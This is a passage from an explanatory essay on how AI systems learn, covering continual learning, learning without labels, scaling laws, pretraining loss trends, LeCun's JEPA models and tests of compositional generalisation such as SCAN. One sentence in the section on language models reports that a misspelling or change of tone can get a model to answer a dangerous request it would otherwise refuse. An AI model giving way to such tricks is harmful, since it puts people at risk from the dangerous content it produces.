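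*a bad definition of agi*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, criticizes the rule about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call searchable stores and long inputs "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. But they allow a model to write out its reasoning, which uses its strength at writing to make up for a weakness in logic. The essay asks what principle permits one and forbids the other. It gives the example of a hypothetical mind that would fail the test even though its parts, each stupid by itself, together think as well as a person.

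This objection is right in principle. If we are asking what a system can do, its notes count as part of the system, especially when they come with the product. But a system allowed to use notes in the test might still score badly. The Oxford comma would be easy to record. To remember a film or recognise a voice from two days ago, the system would have to know what to write down before anyone asked, and a written description of a voice is much less useful for recognising it than having heard it.

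In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja (one of Hendrycks's co-authors) and Hiscott (2025) say that continual learning needs a breakthrough, perhaps in the form of lasting changes to the weights. They think it would probably be about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, rather than a new paradigm on the scale of the transformer.

### Must learning never stop?

Richard Sutton, who drew the bitter lesson from the history of AI, thinks freezing a model is a mistake. "All learning is continual", he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast about the company he founded with Javed, his former student. They argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulation. An agent can therefore learn only an approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.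 A frozen model cannot make these adjustments.

Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but the published experiments don't establish that. They measured whether a network can still learn its 2,000th task, not whether it still remembers its first. Learning new tasks and remembering old ones may even conflict, because a unit that holds rarely needed knowledge looks much like a unit that does nothing.

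His larger design has a more promising answer. In Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every component learns all the time, and each weight has its own step size, which the system also learns. In the bird example, a system that had learned to use a very small step size for feathers could have learned about penguins mostly by changing the weight for swimming, and it would have forgotten little about robins. It is an open question whether a very large network can learn the right step sizes.

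Eliminating forgetting entirely may not be desirable, either. Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* describes a monograph by Yueyang Liu, Benjamin Van Roy and colleagues, who argue that an AI that learns continually has to forget some things. With limited memory in a changing world, it does better to drop what it is unlikely to need again.

The opposing camp thinks that notes and long inputs may be enough. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* concedes that the model itself stays frozen, but compares this to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. *When Memories Get Good* supposes that a task takes 500,000 tokens and leaves 1,000 tokens of notes. At that rate, the notes from a hundred tasks would fill only a tenth of a million-token input. The main limitation, the essay acknowledges, is that notes give a model information but do not make it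 more intelligent, so users have to wait for the next model for greater intelligence.

What an assistant learns in a particular office reaches the next model's weights only if the developer trains on what its users' assistants have written. If the developer does, waiting for the next model may not be so bad, since new ones come out every few months. The arrangement then resembles complementary learning systems, with the notes corresponding to the hippocampus and the next training run to a night's sleep.

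Sutton's side has the stronger argument about skills. Someone learning Mandarin can write down on the first day that the language has four tones, but may still need months of practice to hear them. Similarly, notes can help a frozen network use the features it already has, but can't provide the ones it lacks. Astra's scores suggest that existing features are enough for many more tasks than most people expected. The two sides mainly disagree about how often ordinary work requires features the network lacks, and nobody has measured this well.

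*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes running an agent through a long series of tasks and comparing it at each point with a copy whose memory has been wiped. Most existing tests measure only whether a system can recall a fact. Memory already lets networks learn from a single exposure, keep a record of their users, and sustain a train of thought through a long task. It does not yet let them use experience with one kind of problem to get better at problems they have never seen, as people do over a few years in a job.

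## Experiments on learning without labels

The augmented hypothesis added memory and unsupervised learning to deep learning. Optimists expected even more from unsupervised learning than from memory, because raw experience is much more plentiful than labels.

Geoffrey Hinton made a numerical argument for learning without labels in a 2014 question-and-answer session on Reddit. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so there are about 100,000 synapses to set for every second of life. No teacher can provide corrections that fast, and only the senses supply anything like enough information.

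By the same reckoning, the labels gave the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 very little to learn from. There were 1.2 million labels of ten bits each, which makes 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit for each of the network's 60 million weights. One uncompressed photograph of 256 × 256 pixels has 1.6 million bits, so eight photographs hold more bits than all the labels together. But most of those bits record details like the exact grain of a carpet, so the count is an upper limit on what a learner could get from a picture, and the useful part may be far smaller.

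In a conference talk in December 2016, Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of the cake, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He estimated that a machine gets a few bits of information from an occasional reward, but millions from predicting the data itself. *Deep Learning for AI* gives the example of people learning to drive with a few hours of practice. LeCun's idea would explain this, because people have already spent years watching how things move.

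### The cat network

In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled images, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 computers. The network had to encode each image in the activity of its hidden units and rebuild the image from that code. The error was the difference between the original and the copy, so training required no labels. A penalty on activity kept most units inactive most of the time, which favoured units that respond to something distinctive.

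Le and colleagues then searched the trained network for units that responded to particular things. The best face unit told faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, and the best cat unit managed about 75%. Answering "no" every time would have scored about 65%, so the famous cat detector was rather poor. The researchers needed labelled pictures to find it, but the network had developed it without labels. After further training with labels, the network sorted images into some 20,000 ImageNet categories with 15.8% accuracy, against about 9% for the best earlier system.

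A few months later, Krizhevsky's network, trained only on labelled images, won the ImageNet contest, and supervised learning dominated computer vision for years. Until then, researchers had used unsupervised learning to get deep networks to train at all. As *Deep Learning for AI* recounts, they taught one layer to reconstruct its input, the next to reconstruct the first layer's activity, and so on, and used labels only at the end. Better units made this unnecessary. But features learned from plentiful unlabelled data still helped a network generalise when labels were few, and this benefit turned out to be very large for language.

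### Predicting the next word

Text comes with a ready-made exercise. The network reads up to some point and gives a probability to every word that might come next, and training then compares this with the word that did come next. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word:

L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of words (in practice, tokens) and xₜ is the word in position t. If the network gives the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, their losses are 1 bit and 3 bits, for an average of 2. A word given a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Raising 2 to the power of the average gives the perplexity, here 2² = 4, so the network did as well as someone choosing blindly among four equally likely words each time. Developers usually take natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still)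 not plateauing*), which changes the average from 2 to 1.39 but leaves the perplexity at 4.

As Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*, a suitable code can store a text in almost exactly the total number of bits the formula gives, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), builds on this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the many methods of modern AI are mostly ways of using what comes from training one big compressor.

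In 2017, Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased, an early sign that predicting text teaches a network more than spelling. This unit detected sentiment much better than the cat unit detected cats, and again the network had learned without labels.

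### From prediction to understanding

Ilya Sutskever's favourite illustration of how predicting words could produce something like thought is a detective novel whose last page reveals the murderer's name. To predict that name, a reader must have followed the clues, alibis and motives. More generally, text is the product of people, events and arguments, and the best way to predict it is to represent whatever produced it. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team similarly held that a model which predicts unseen data well must have discovered structure in it.

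The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller answered this sort of claim in 2020 with a thought experiment. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands, listens to the residents chat for a long time, and learns to imitate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other resident, who asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus can make fluent small talk, but it can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick. On this view, a language model copies the surface patterns of text and has no access to what the text is about.

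Strictly, the detective argument applies only to a perfect predictor, and no network predicts perfectly. Training pushes an imperfect predictor only weakly towards understanding the plot. Suppose a book of 100,000 words has eight equally likely suspects. Solving the case reduces the total loss by three bits, once, which lowers the average loss by 0.00003 bits a word, while grammar helps prediction in every sentence. A network should therefore learn surface patterns first and plots last, which is roughly the order in which language models improved. A large gain in understanding can also appear as only a tiny drop in loss, as the GPT-4.5 team believed.

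Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the bear question, and its advice was hopeless. Later models handle such questions easily. Bender and Koller can reply that the newer models have read far more about bears and still don't know what the word refers to. They may be right about meaning, but that doesn't settle how much such a system can do. Researchers can also test whether a network has a model of the world by looking for one inside it.

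### The scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that the loss falls very predictably as networks get more parameters, data and computation. A DeepMind team under Jordan Hoffmann published the most widely used formula in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- N is the number of parameters. The term A/Nᵅ is the loss that comes from the network being too small.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text. The term B/Dᵝ is the loss that comes from having seen too little of it.
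- E is what would remain with an infinite network and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

The other letters are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to over 400 training runs: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in natural units. They used the fit to argue that DeepMind's own model Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and they trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, with about the same amount of computation.

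| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total, with E | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla duly did better, including on a broad exam of school and professional subjects (about 68% against 60%).

Improvement gets expensive quickly. With these constants, halving the loss from limited data takes 12 times as much text. (A 2024 re-analysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found a larger β, which brings this down to between six and seven times.)

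The formula was fitted to one kind of network and one kind of text, and its constants change with either. E is only the part of the loss that these networks gave no sign of removing, so it could include structure that a better method would find. Most importantly, the formula predicts only the loss. When OpenAI published its models' losses in November 2026, the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026), and he seems to be right.

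### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the standard example of scaling up learning without labels. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about 8 million web pages. It could answer some questions about a passage and produce a crude summary of an article if someone added "TL;DR:" at the end. GPT-3, released a year later, had nearly the same design and was also trained to predict the next token, but it had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

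GPT-3 could pick up much more from its input than earlier models could. Given a few worked sums, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while a version with 13 billion parameters failed about half the time. This ability, called in-context learning, also let it use the word "farduddle" after one definition. Nobody had trained GPT-3 for it directly, but in hindsight, training a network to predict the next word does reward it. The web is full of lists, tables and quizzes in which the first few entries set a pattern, and a network that picks up the pattern predicts the rest more accurately.

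GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain this, because its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of the problems and found only 17. However, it scored about 26% on four-digit additions and about 9% on five-digit ones, a much sharper drop than one would expect from someone who knows how to carry. GPT-3 had evidently learned something between a list of answers and the rule for addition. Neither the detective novel nor the octopus example would quite lead one to expect this.

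For a few years afterwards, the extreme connectionist hypothesis looked more plausible than it ever had, because scaling up an unchanged method had produced a kind of learning that nobody had designed.

### Is there enough text?

In his December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, Sutskever said that pretraining as we know it, the long first stage of next-word prediction, would end. He said that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. Earlier that year, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI had estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

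In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure what has driven progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of text, then trained small networks on combinations of the two. Better data was worth as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and better model recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had liked. Later collections drew on the whole web and used trained filters to choose the text that improves a network most.

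This can support either side. If progress came from data, it should stall because the data are finite. But much of the gain came from choosing text well. Patel and Han think that choice matters less for large networks, which have spare capacity to absorb mediocre text, and that better models helped mainly by making very large training runs possible. They did not test synthetic text, which models generate to train other models. Developers use a lot of it, and the dispute probably depends on whether it can substitute for more internet text.

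### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Meanwhile, reinforcement learning became a larger part of training. Starting in 2024, developers added a long stage of it in which a pretrained model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Language models that predict text equally well can still score differently on benchmarks. Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, compared such models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and Faisal reports his figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a pretraining loss of 0.902 to 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*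 (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found a similar pattern across 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. The best of them gained 13.3 points a year on a similar index. Among models whose base networks predict text equally well, scores still rose 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the recent progress in these models came from outside pretraining, or at least from things that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, and a trend for those models two to three times as steep as for others.

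A single right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, and it can teach a model so much only because of pretraining. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries will give training about five successes to reinforce in every hundred. A network with random weights that picks from 50,000 tokens would hit a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ tries. Raschka's summary is that pretraining gives a model knowledge and the later stages let it access that knowledge. LeCun's picture holds to the extent that reinforcement learning (the cherry) depends on pretraining (the cake), but he surely didn't expect reinforcement learning to account for half of the improvement.

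Researchers also returned to using labels. In 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that about 40 contractors had written or ranked. People preferred the answers from one of the fine-tuned models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

By late 2025 it was reasonable to think that further pretraining would bring little improvement. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from work done after pretraining.

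Progress then sped up again. Pachocki's post in November 2026 gave the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The typical probability a model assigned to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

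The scaling formula predicts the opposite. If parameters and data each grow by a constant factor every year, their terms in the formula each shrink by a constant proportion, so the yearly drop gets smaller each time. Something besides steady growth must have changed.

The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. A LessWrong user called gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described its early 2026 model as combining two years of research. If so, the kink reflects one company's difficulties more than the method. The measurement may also be flawed. The sample of code is small, the models don't all divide text into tokens in the same way, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would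 improve their results on a test made of code. In Ivanov's open models, at least, the results were similar whether the test text was code or web pages.

I would not extrapolate the steeper line, but catching up is still progress. Models gained more from text than people in 2025 expected, which counts against the stronger readings of Sutskever's forecast. It is less clear that this supports scaling. Faisal reports that most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, well below outside estimates, because methods had improved faster than computation had grown.

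### LeCun's objection and the JEPA models

LeCun still thinks most learning should happen without labels, but he objects to most of the field using text as the training data. Text leaves out most of what any toddler or cat knows about the physical world, because people seldom write it down, and he thinks machines will have to learn it from video.

Predicting video is much harder than predicting text. A language model can give a probability for each of its 50,000 or so tokens. A small colour frame of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, each with 256 possible settings, so there are far too many possible frames to list. If the network instead outputs a single best guess, the result is a blur. For example, if a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, each pixel it might cover is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The guess with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, so the network draws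 a half-bright ball on each side. In 2021, *Deep Learning for AI* called the problem of properly representing such possibilities essentially unsolved.

LeCun's answer is to stop predicting pixels. In a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022, training goes like this:

1. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers.
2. A second encoder does the same for a part that the first one can't see.
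3. A third network, the predictor, tries to get from the first list to the second.
4. The error is the distance between the predicted list and the actual one.

The encoders can leave out whatever is unpredictable, such as the flutter of individual leaves, and keep what helps predict the rest. But if both encoders output the same numbers for every video, the error is zero even though the network has learned nothing. One remedy is to leave the second encoder out of gradient descent and make its weights a slow-moving average of the first one's.

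Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta, where LeCun then worked, compared this with the alternatives in 2025. They showed trained networks pairs of videos, one of which broke the laws of physics, for instance when an object vanished behind a screen, and checked which video produced the larger prediction error. On one such test, the video model V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time. A network trained to predict pixels and language models that accept video both did little better than chance. This is the best direct evidence for LeCun's view. Later that year, however, V-JEPA's successor also did little better than chance on a harder version of the test.

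That successor, V-JEPA 2, learned from over a million hours of video. Its developers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of robot arm recordings to predict the result of each movement. For each task, the system gets a photograph of the goal, tries out many movements in its predictor, makes the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and then repeats the process. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, compared with four minutes using a model that generates video. A 2026 version, V-JEPA 2.1, had a grasping success rate 20 percentage points higher.

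These results are good for 62 hours of robot data but far from general cognition. The arm needed photographs of the intermediate steps for the longer tasks, and its performance depended on the camera's position. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to pursue the approach in his own company.

His argument against pixels has weakened, since today's generators produce sharp video. They avoid the blur by removing noise from a picture in many small steps instead of guessing the whole picture at once. His claim that predicting every detail wastes effort still stands, and the planning times support it. His argument against text has weakened more. Models that began with next-word prediction have become excellent at programming and mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was simply the wrong task. It may well be the wrong task for learning physical skills, such as loading a dishwasher.

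### Who deserves the credit?

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild does not think this was unsupervised learning. In *The New Associationism* (2026), he argues that supervised learning underlies nearly all of modern AI. A language model learns from pairs of an input and a right answer, just as the ImageNet network did, except that the right answer is the next word, which is already in the text. An image generator learns from pictures with added noise, and the right answer is the noise.

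Even learning from rewards can take this form. A chess program receives the result only at the end of the game, but it can learn to predict its chance of winning from each position by using its own later estimate as the right answer. If it estimates 0.6 and, a move later, 0.8, the earlier estimate counts as 0.2 too low, and training raises it slightly.

Richard Sutton, who helped develop that method, has said that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature, since squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild agrees that nature provides no labels, but replies that animals may make their own. According to one theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects itself. Dopamine signals in mammals also follow errors in predicted reward, much as the chess program's corrections do.

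This disagreement is partly about what "supervision" means. If any target counts as supervision, then the cat network was also supervised, because its target was the picture itself, and it is hard to say what would count as unsupervised learning. Rothschild acknowledges that almost any problem can be given some score, but says the real discovery is that so many could be put in a form that gradient descent can solve. Not all problems can be, and a network trained on the motions of physical objects, for example, doesn't recover Newton's laws without special help.

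His account fits the newest ingredient, learning from reward, least well. When a model fails at a proof, the reward indicates that the attempt was bad but not what a good one would have been, which a label would have supplied.

The optimists of the 2010s were right about what they cared about most, that models could learn without people writing labels. They were wrong, or at least lucky, about learning from raw experience, because language models learn from sentences rather than the light and sound that babies get. The people who wrote those sentences had already divided the world into things worth mentioning and often worked out what follows from what. Every "free" label in next-word prediction is a word that somebody chose. Progress from unlabelled video, where nobody has done this work in advance, has been real but much slower.

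Rothschild's point is also a problem for the extreme connectionist hypothesis. Scale would have achieved little if nobody had found training tasks that are easy to set and that a network can only do well by learning something useful. Researchers spent years on reconstruction before they turned to next-word prediction, which looks obvious now, and LeCun thinks they still haven't found the right task for video. Finding such a task requires a good idea about what a network should practise, but not a theory of how people think.

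## Tests of combining known parts in new ways

A network that predicts text well may have learned general ways of combining words, or it may only have learned a vast number of particular combinations. To find out which, researchers leave certain combinations of familiar parts out of training and then test the network on them. They also need to check that the network has learned the task at all, usually by testing it on held-out examples chosen at random. If it does well on the random examples but badly on the combinations they chose, it has trouble recombining the parts.

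### "Jump" and "turn left"

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, which the psychologist Brenden Lake and the computational linguist Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017). It has 20,910 commands made from 13 English words, and a network must translate each one into a list of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks and tested them on several kinds of commands left out of the training data.

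| Held-out commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

The networks were very good at ordinary generalisation. One trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the rest right. But in the "jump" test, where they had learned "jump" only by itself and "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations, they almost always failed on commands such as "jump twice".

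"Turn left" was easier because the network had already produced the turning action in response to many other commands. To "walk left", for example, it has to turn left and then walk. But it had produced the jumping action only in response to the one-word command "jump". This is much like Marcus's example of copying digits, since the rule "jump only when the whole command is 'jump'" fits the training data perfectly.

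The test may be unfair. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had themselves worried that nothing in the data showed that jumping was the same sort of action as walking, so they added a few commands to the training data that combined "jump" with other words. With eight of these, the best network got 38% of the remaining "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88%. The network learned to combine "jump" only gradually, whereas someone who had grasped the rule would need one or two examples at most.

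*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up by João Loula and colleagues that used only familiar words in unfamiliar arrangements, such as "jump around right". The networks did better, but Loula and colleagues concluded that the networks still had not learned the rules. Even the successes in the original experiment were odd, since one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

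### Practice with invented languages

Lake and Baroni had suggested that a network might learn to recombine words if it practised on many small languages with similar rules. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). Meta-learning means learning how to learn, in this case how to pick up a new language from a few examples.

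They first gave the task to 25 people, whom they recruited online. The participants saw 14 examples in which invented words stood for rows of coloured discs, then had to work out ten new instructions with the examples still on the screen. The words and colours varied from person to person, but one version goes like this:

- "Dax" is a red disc, "wif" is green, "lug" is blue and "zup" is yellow.
- "Fep" repeats the disc before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
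- "Blicket" surrounds the disc after it with copies of the disc before it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

The examples use "zup" only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. Someone who reads "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" therefore has to apply the other words to it for the first time. The examples also show that "kiki" comes last, which leaves three steps:

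1. "Dax blicket zup" gives red, yellow, red.
2. "Zup fep" gives yellow, yellow, yellow.
3. "Kiki" swaps the two halves, so the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red.

People got 80.7% of the instructions right, and 72.5% of the instructions that required longer answers than any in the examples. In about a quarter of their mistakes, they gave every word exactly one disc, as if "fep" were also a colour.

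The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own language, in which the words had new meanings and different rules replaced those for "fep", "blicket" and "kiki". The input for each question included that episode's examples. Because the meanings kept changing, the network couldn't store them in its weights and had to work them out from the examples, as language models do with in-context learning. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on the language that people had seen, which was excluded from training.

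In the best training run, the network's most likely answer was right every time. The same kind of network trained only on the 14 examples got nothing right. When Lake and Baroni drew answers at random according to the probabilities the network gave them, rather than taking the most likely one, 82.4% were right, close to the human figure, and many of the mistakes resembled human ones. This resemblance is less impressive because they had replaced the correct answer with one that imitated human mistakes in a fifth of the training questions.

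They also applied the method to SCAN by shuffling the meanings of words, so that "jump" might mean walk in one episode and look in the next. On the "jump" test, a transformer got 0.7% right with ordinary training and 99.8% with the shuffling.

That jump in the scores is a good reason for caution about every test of this kind. The earlier failures showed only that certain networks, trained in a certain way on known data, had not learned the rule. A larger network, or one trained differently, might still learn it. But meta-learning also has limits. The new network failed on every SCAN command that needed more actions than any in training.

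Lake and Baroni said they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but conceded that their method does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation that the network hasn't practised. If they are right, a plain transformer can learn to combine words by rule without built-in symbols. It still needed special training, though, and someone had to recognise that it should practise combining words.

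### Retesting the network

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the network that generalised best, which had trained only on correct answers. They kept the same examples, used Lake and Baroni's own code to generate 100 random instructions, and tried each instruction with every assignment of colours to words. The network was always right on 51 of the instructions, sometimes right on 24, and always wrong on 25.

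The network often failed on "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", the instruction worked out above. Lake and Baroni had tested "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which differs by one word, and the network had got that right. But their version is a weak test, because someone who mistakenly applies "blicket" last still gets the correct answer, six yellow discs. With "dax" at the front, the two readings give different answers. The network gave the correct one 46% of the time and the mistaken one about a quarter of the time, and nearly all its other answers fitted no reading.

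The network's accuracy on this instruction also depended on colour, which would make no difference to someone who had understood the rules. The network was right 62% of the time when the word that the examples showed only by itself meant green, but only 16% of the time when it meant yellow. Lake suggested by email that the order of the examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised the average to 64% and the score for yellow to 41%, but yellow remained the worst colour by a wide margin.

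Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the meaning of "fep". In training, words like it had always produced between two and eight discs. The network couldn't learn a version that repeated a disc nine times, or one that left a single disc unchanged. It failed even when the examples already contained the answer and it only had to copy it.

The failure at nine is the least surprising, since the network had never produced a ninth disc in training and Lake and Baroni had already reported trouble with longer outputs. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any rules that produced four discs. It could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, which is harder to excuse because it had practised with three and five.

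They did not test people on any of the new instructions. They strongly suspect that people would do better, and they are surely right about instructions to repeat something four times. But people got about a fifth of the original instructions wrong, and many would probably make mistakes on the longer new ones. The retest shows that the network doesn't apply its rules consistently, but it doesn't show how much worse the network does than a person.

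Woydt and colleagues found similar errors when they tested the network ten times on each of Lake and Baroni's test languages. On the three languages where it did worst, it answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly. In one of these, it treated a word that meant "twice" as if it meant "thrice", although the language already had a word for "thrice". They seem to have used the version that had learned to imitate human mistakes, which should be wrong about a fifth of the time, but that would not explain a score of 41%.

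They also questioned how new the test languages were. Of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had set aside for checking, 179 used a set of rules that had already appeared in training under different words and colours. The network might therefore have memorised common sets of rules and learned to spot which word went with which rule. That would be a useful skill, but a much narrower one than learning new rules from examples.

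Neither Lake nor Baroni seems to have published a direct reply to the retests. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that even a perfect score would not have explained *why* minds are systematic. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) interprets the original challenge the same way.

One possible explanation is that the network recombines words because it practised little else. That is adequate for the network but not for children, who don't practise on 100,000 invented languages. Lake and Baroni agreed that their procedure is not a realistic account of childhood. They suggested that children might get better at combining words through more ordinary kinds of practice, which is plausible but doesn't follow from their experiment.

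### Language models

Ordinary text may provide some of this practice. In an early experiment, Lake and Baroni showed a small translation network the sentence "I am daxy" 1,000 times, along with its French translation. They then tested it on eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy", and it translated only one correctly. Three years later, GPT-3 could use the made-up word "farduddle" after being given one definition.

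Lake and four other cognitive scientists were optimistic about such progress in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). They pointed out that language models can prove in the style of Shakespeare that there are infinitely many primes, and that image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training text. In conversation, language models also seldom seem able to think one thought but not closely related ones.

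Griffiths and colleagues acknowledged that a gap remains. For instance, a misspelling or a change of tone can get a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. But people are inconsistent too. They often judge an argument valid because they believe its conclusion, and language models make the same mistake. Griffiths and colleagues think symbols and rules may still best describe the problems that minds have to solve, but that flexible combination is no longer good evidence that minds solve them by manipulating symbols.

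Woydt and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite in the same year, that networks have not yet learned to combine things systematically. Much of the disagreement is about what standard networks should meet. Griffiths and colleagues wanted them to do about as well as people on the same tests, whereas Woydt and colleagues wanted a system that consistently avoids unsystematic errors, meaning errors that don't follow from a mistaken rule. By that standard a system may misread "kiki" as long as it does so the same way every time. This requirement is sensible for a machine people have to rely on, but too strict as a test of whether a machine thinks as people do, because people also have random lapses.

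They also complained that Lake and Baroni's network had to answer in one go and could not check its guess about a rule against the examples. They acknowledged that models trained to reason in writing might do better. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) tested something close to this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The model had to apply a series of operations to a row of symbols, such as reversing it or removing duplicates. As in the "jump" test, one operation appeared in training only by itself, while the others also appeared in series of three or five.

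When the model wrote out the result of each step, it solved between 94% and almost 100% of new three-step problems, depending on which operation had appeared alone. It solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems. Without written steps, it did far worse. When "reverse" was the operation that had appeared alone, accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to 54% on three-step problems and from 87% to 6% on nine-step problems.

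As in the cups problem, writing things down means the model has to do only one familiar operation at a time. Liang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the error on the whole problem is at most a fixed multiple of the sum of the errors on the steps. The notes have to be complete for this to work. When the model stopped recording its current input and the operations still to come, its average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

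Whether a network that relies on such notes is itself systematic or merely uses a symbol system depends mostly on whether the notes count as part of the network.

Language models pose a further problem, because nobody knows exactly which combinations were in their training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this combination leakage. An experimenter can keep "jump twice" out of a small training set but not out of the internet, so a right answer may come from memory. Qwen3-4B's training data no doubt included a good deal about reversing lists before Liang and colleagues trained it further. That earlier training can't explain the difference that written steps made, because the model had it with or without them, but it may have raised the scores.

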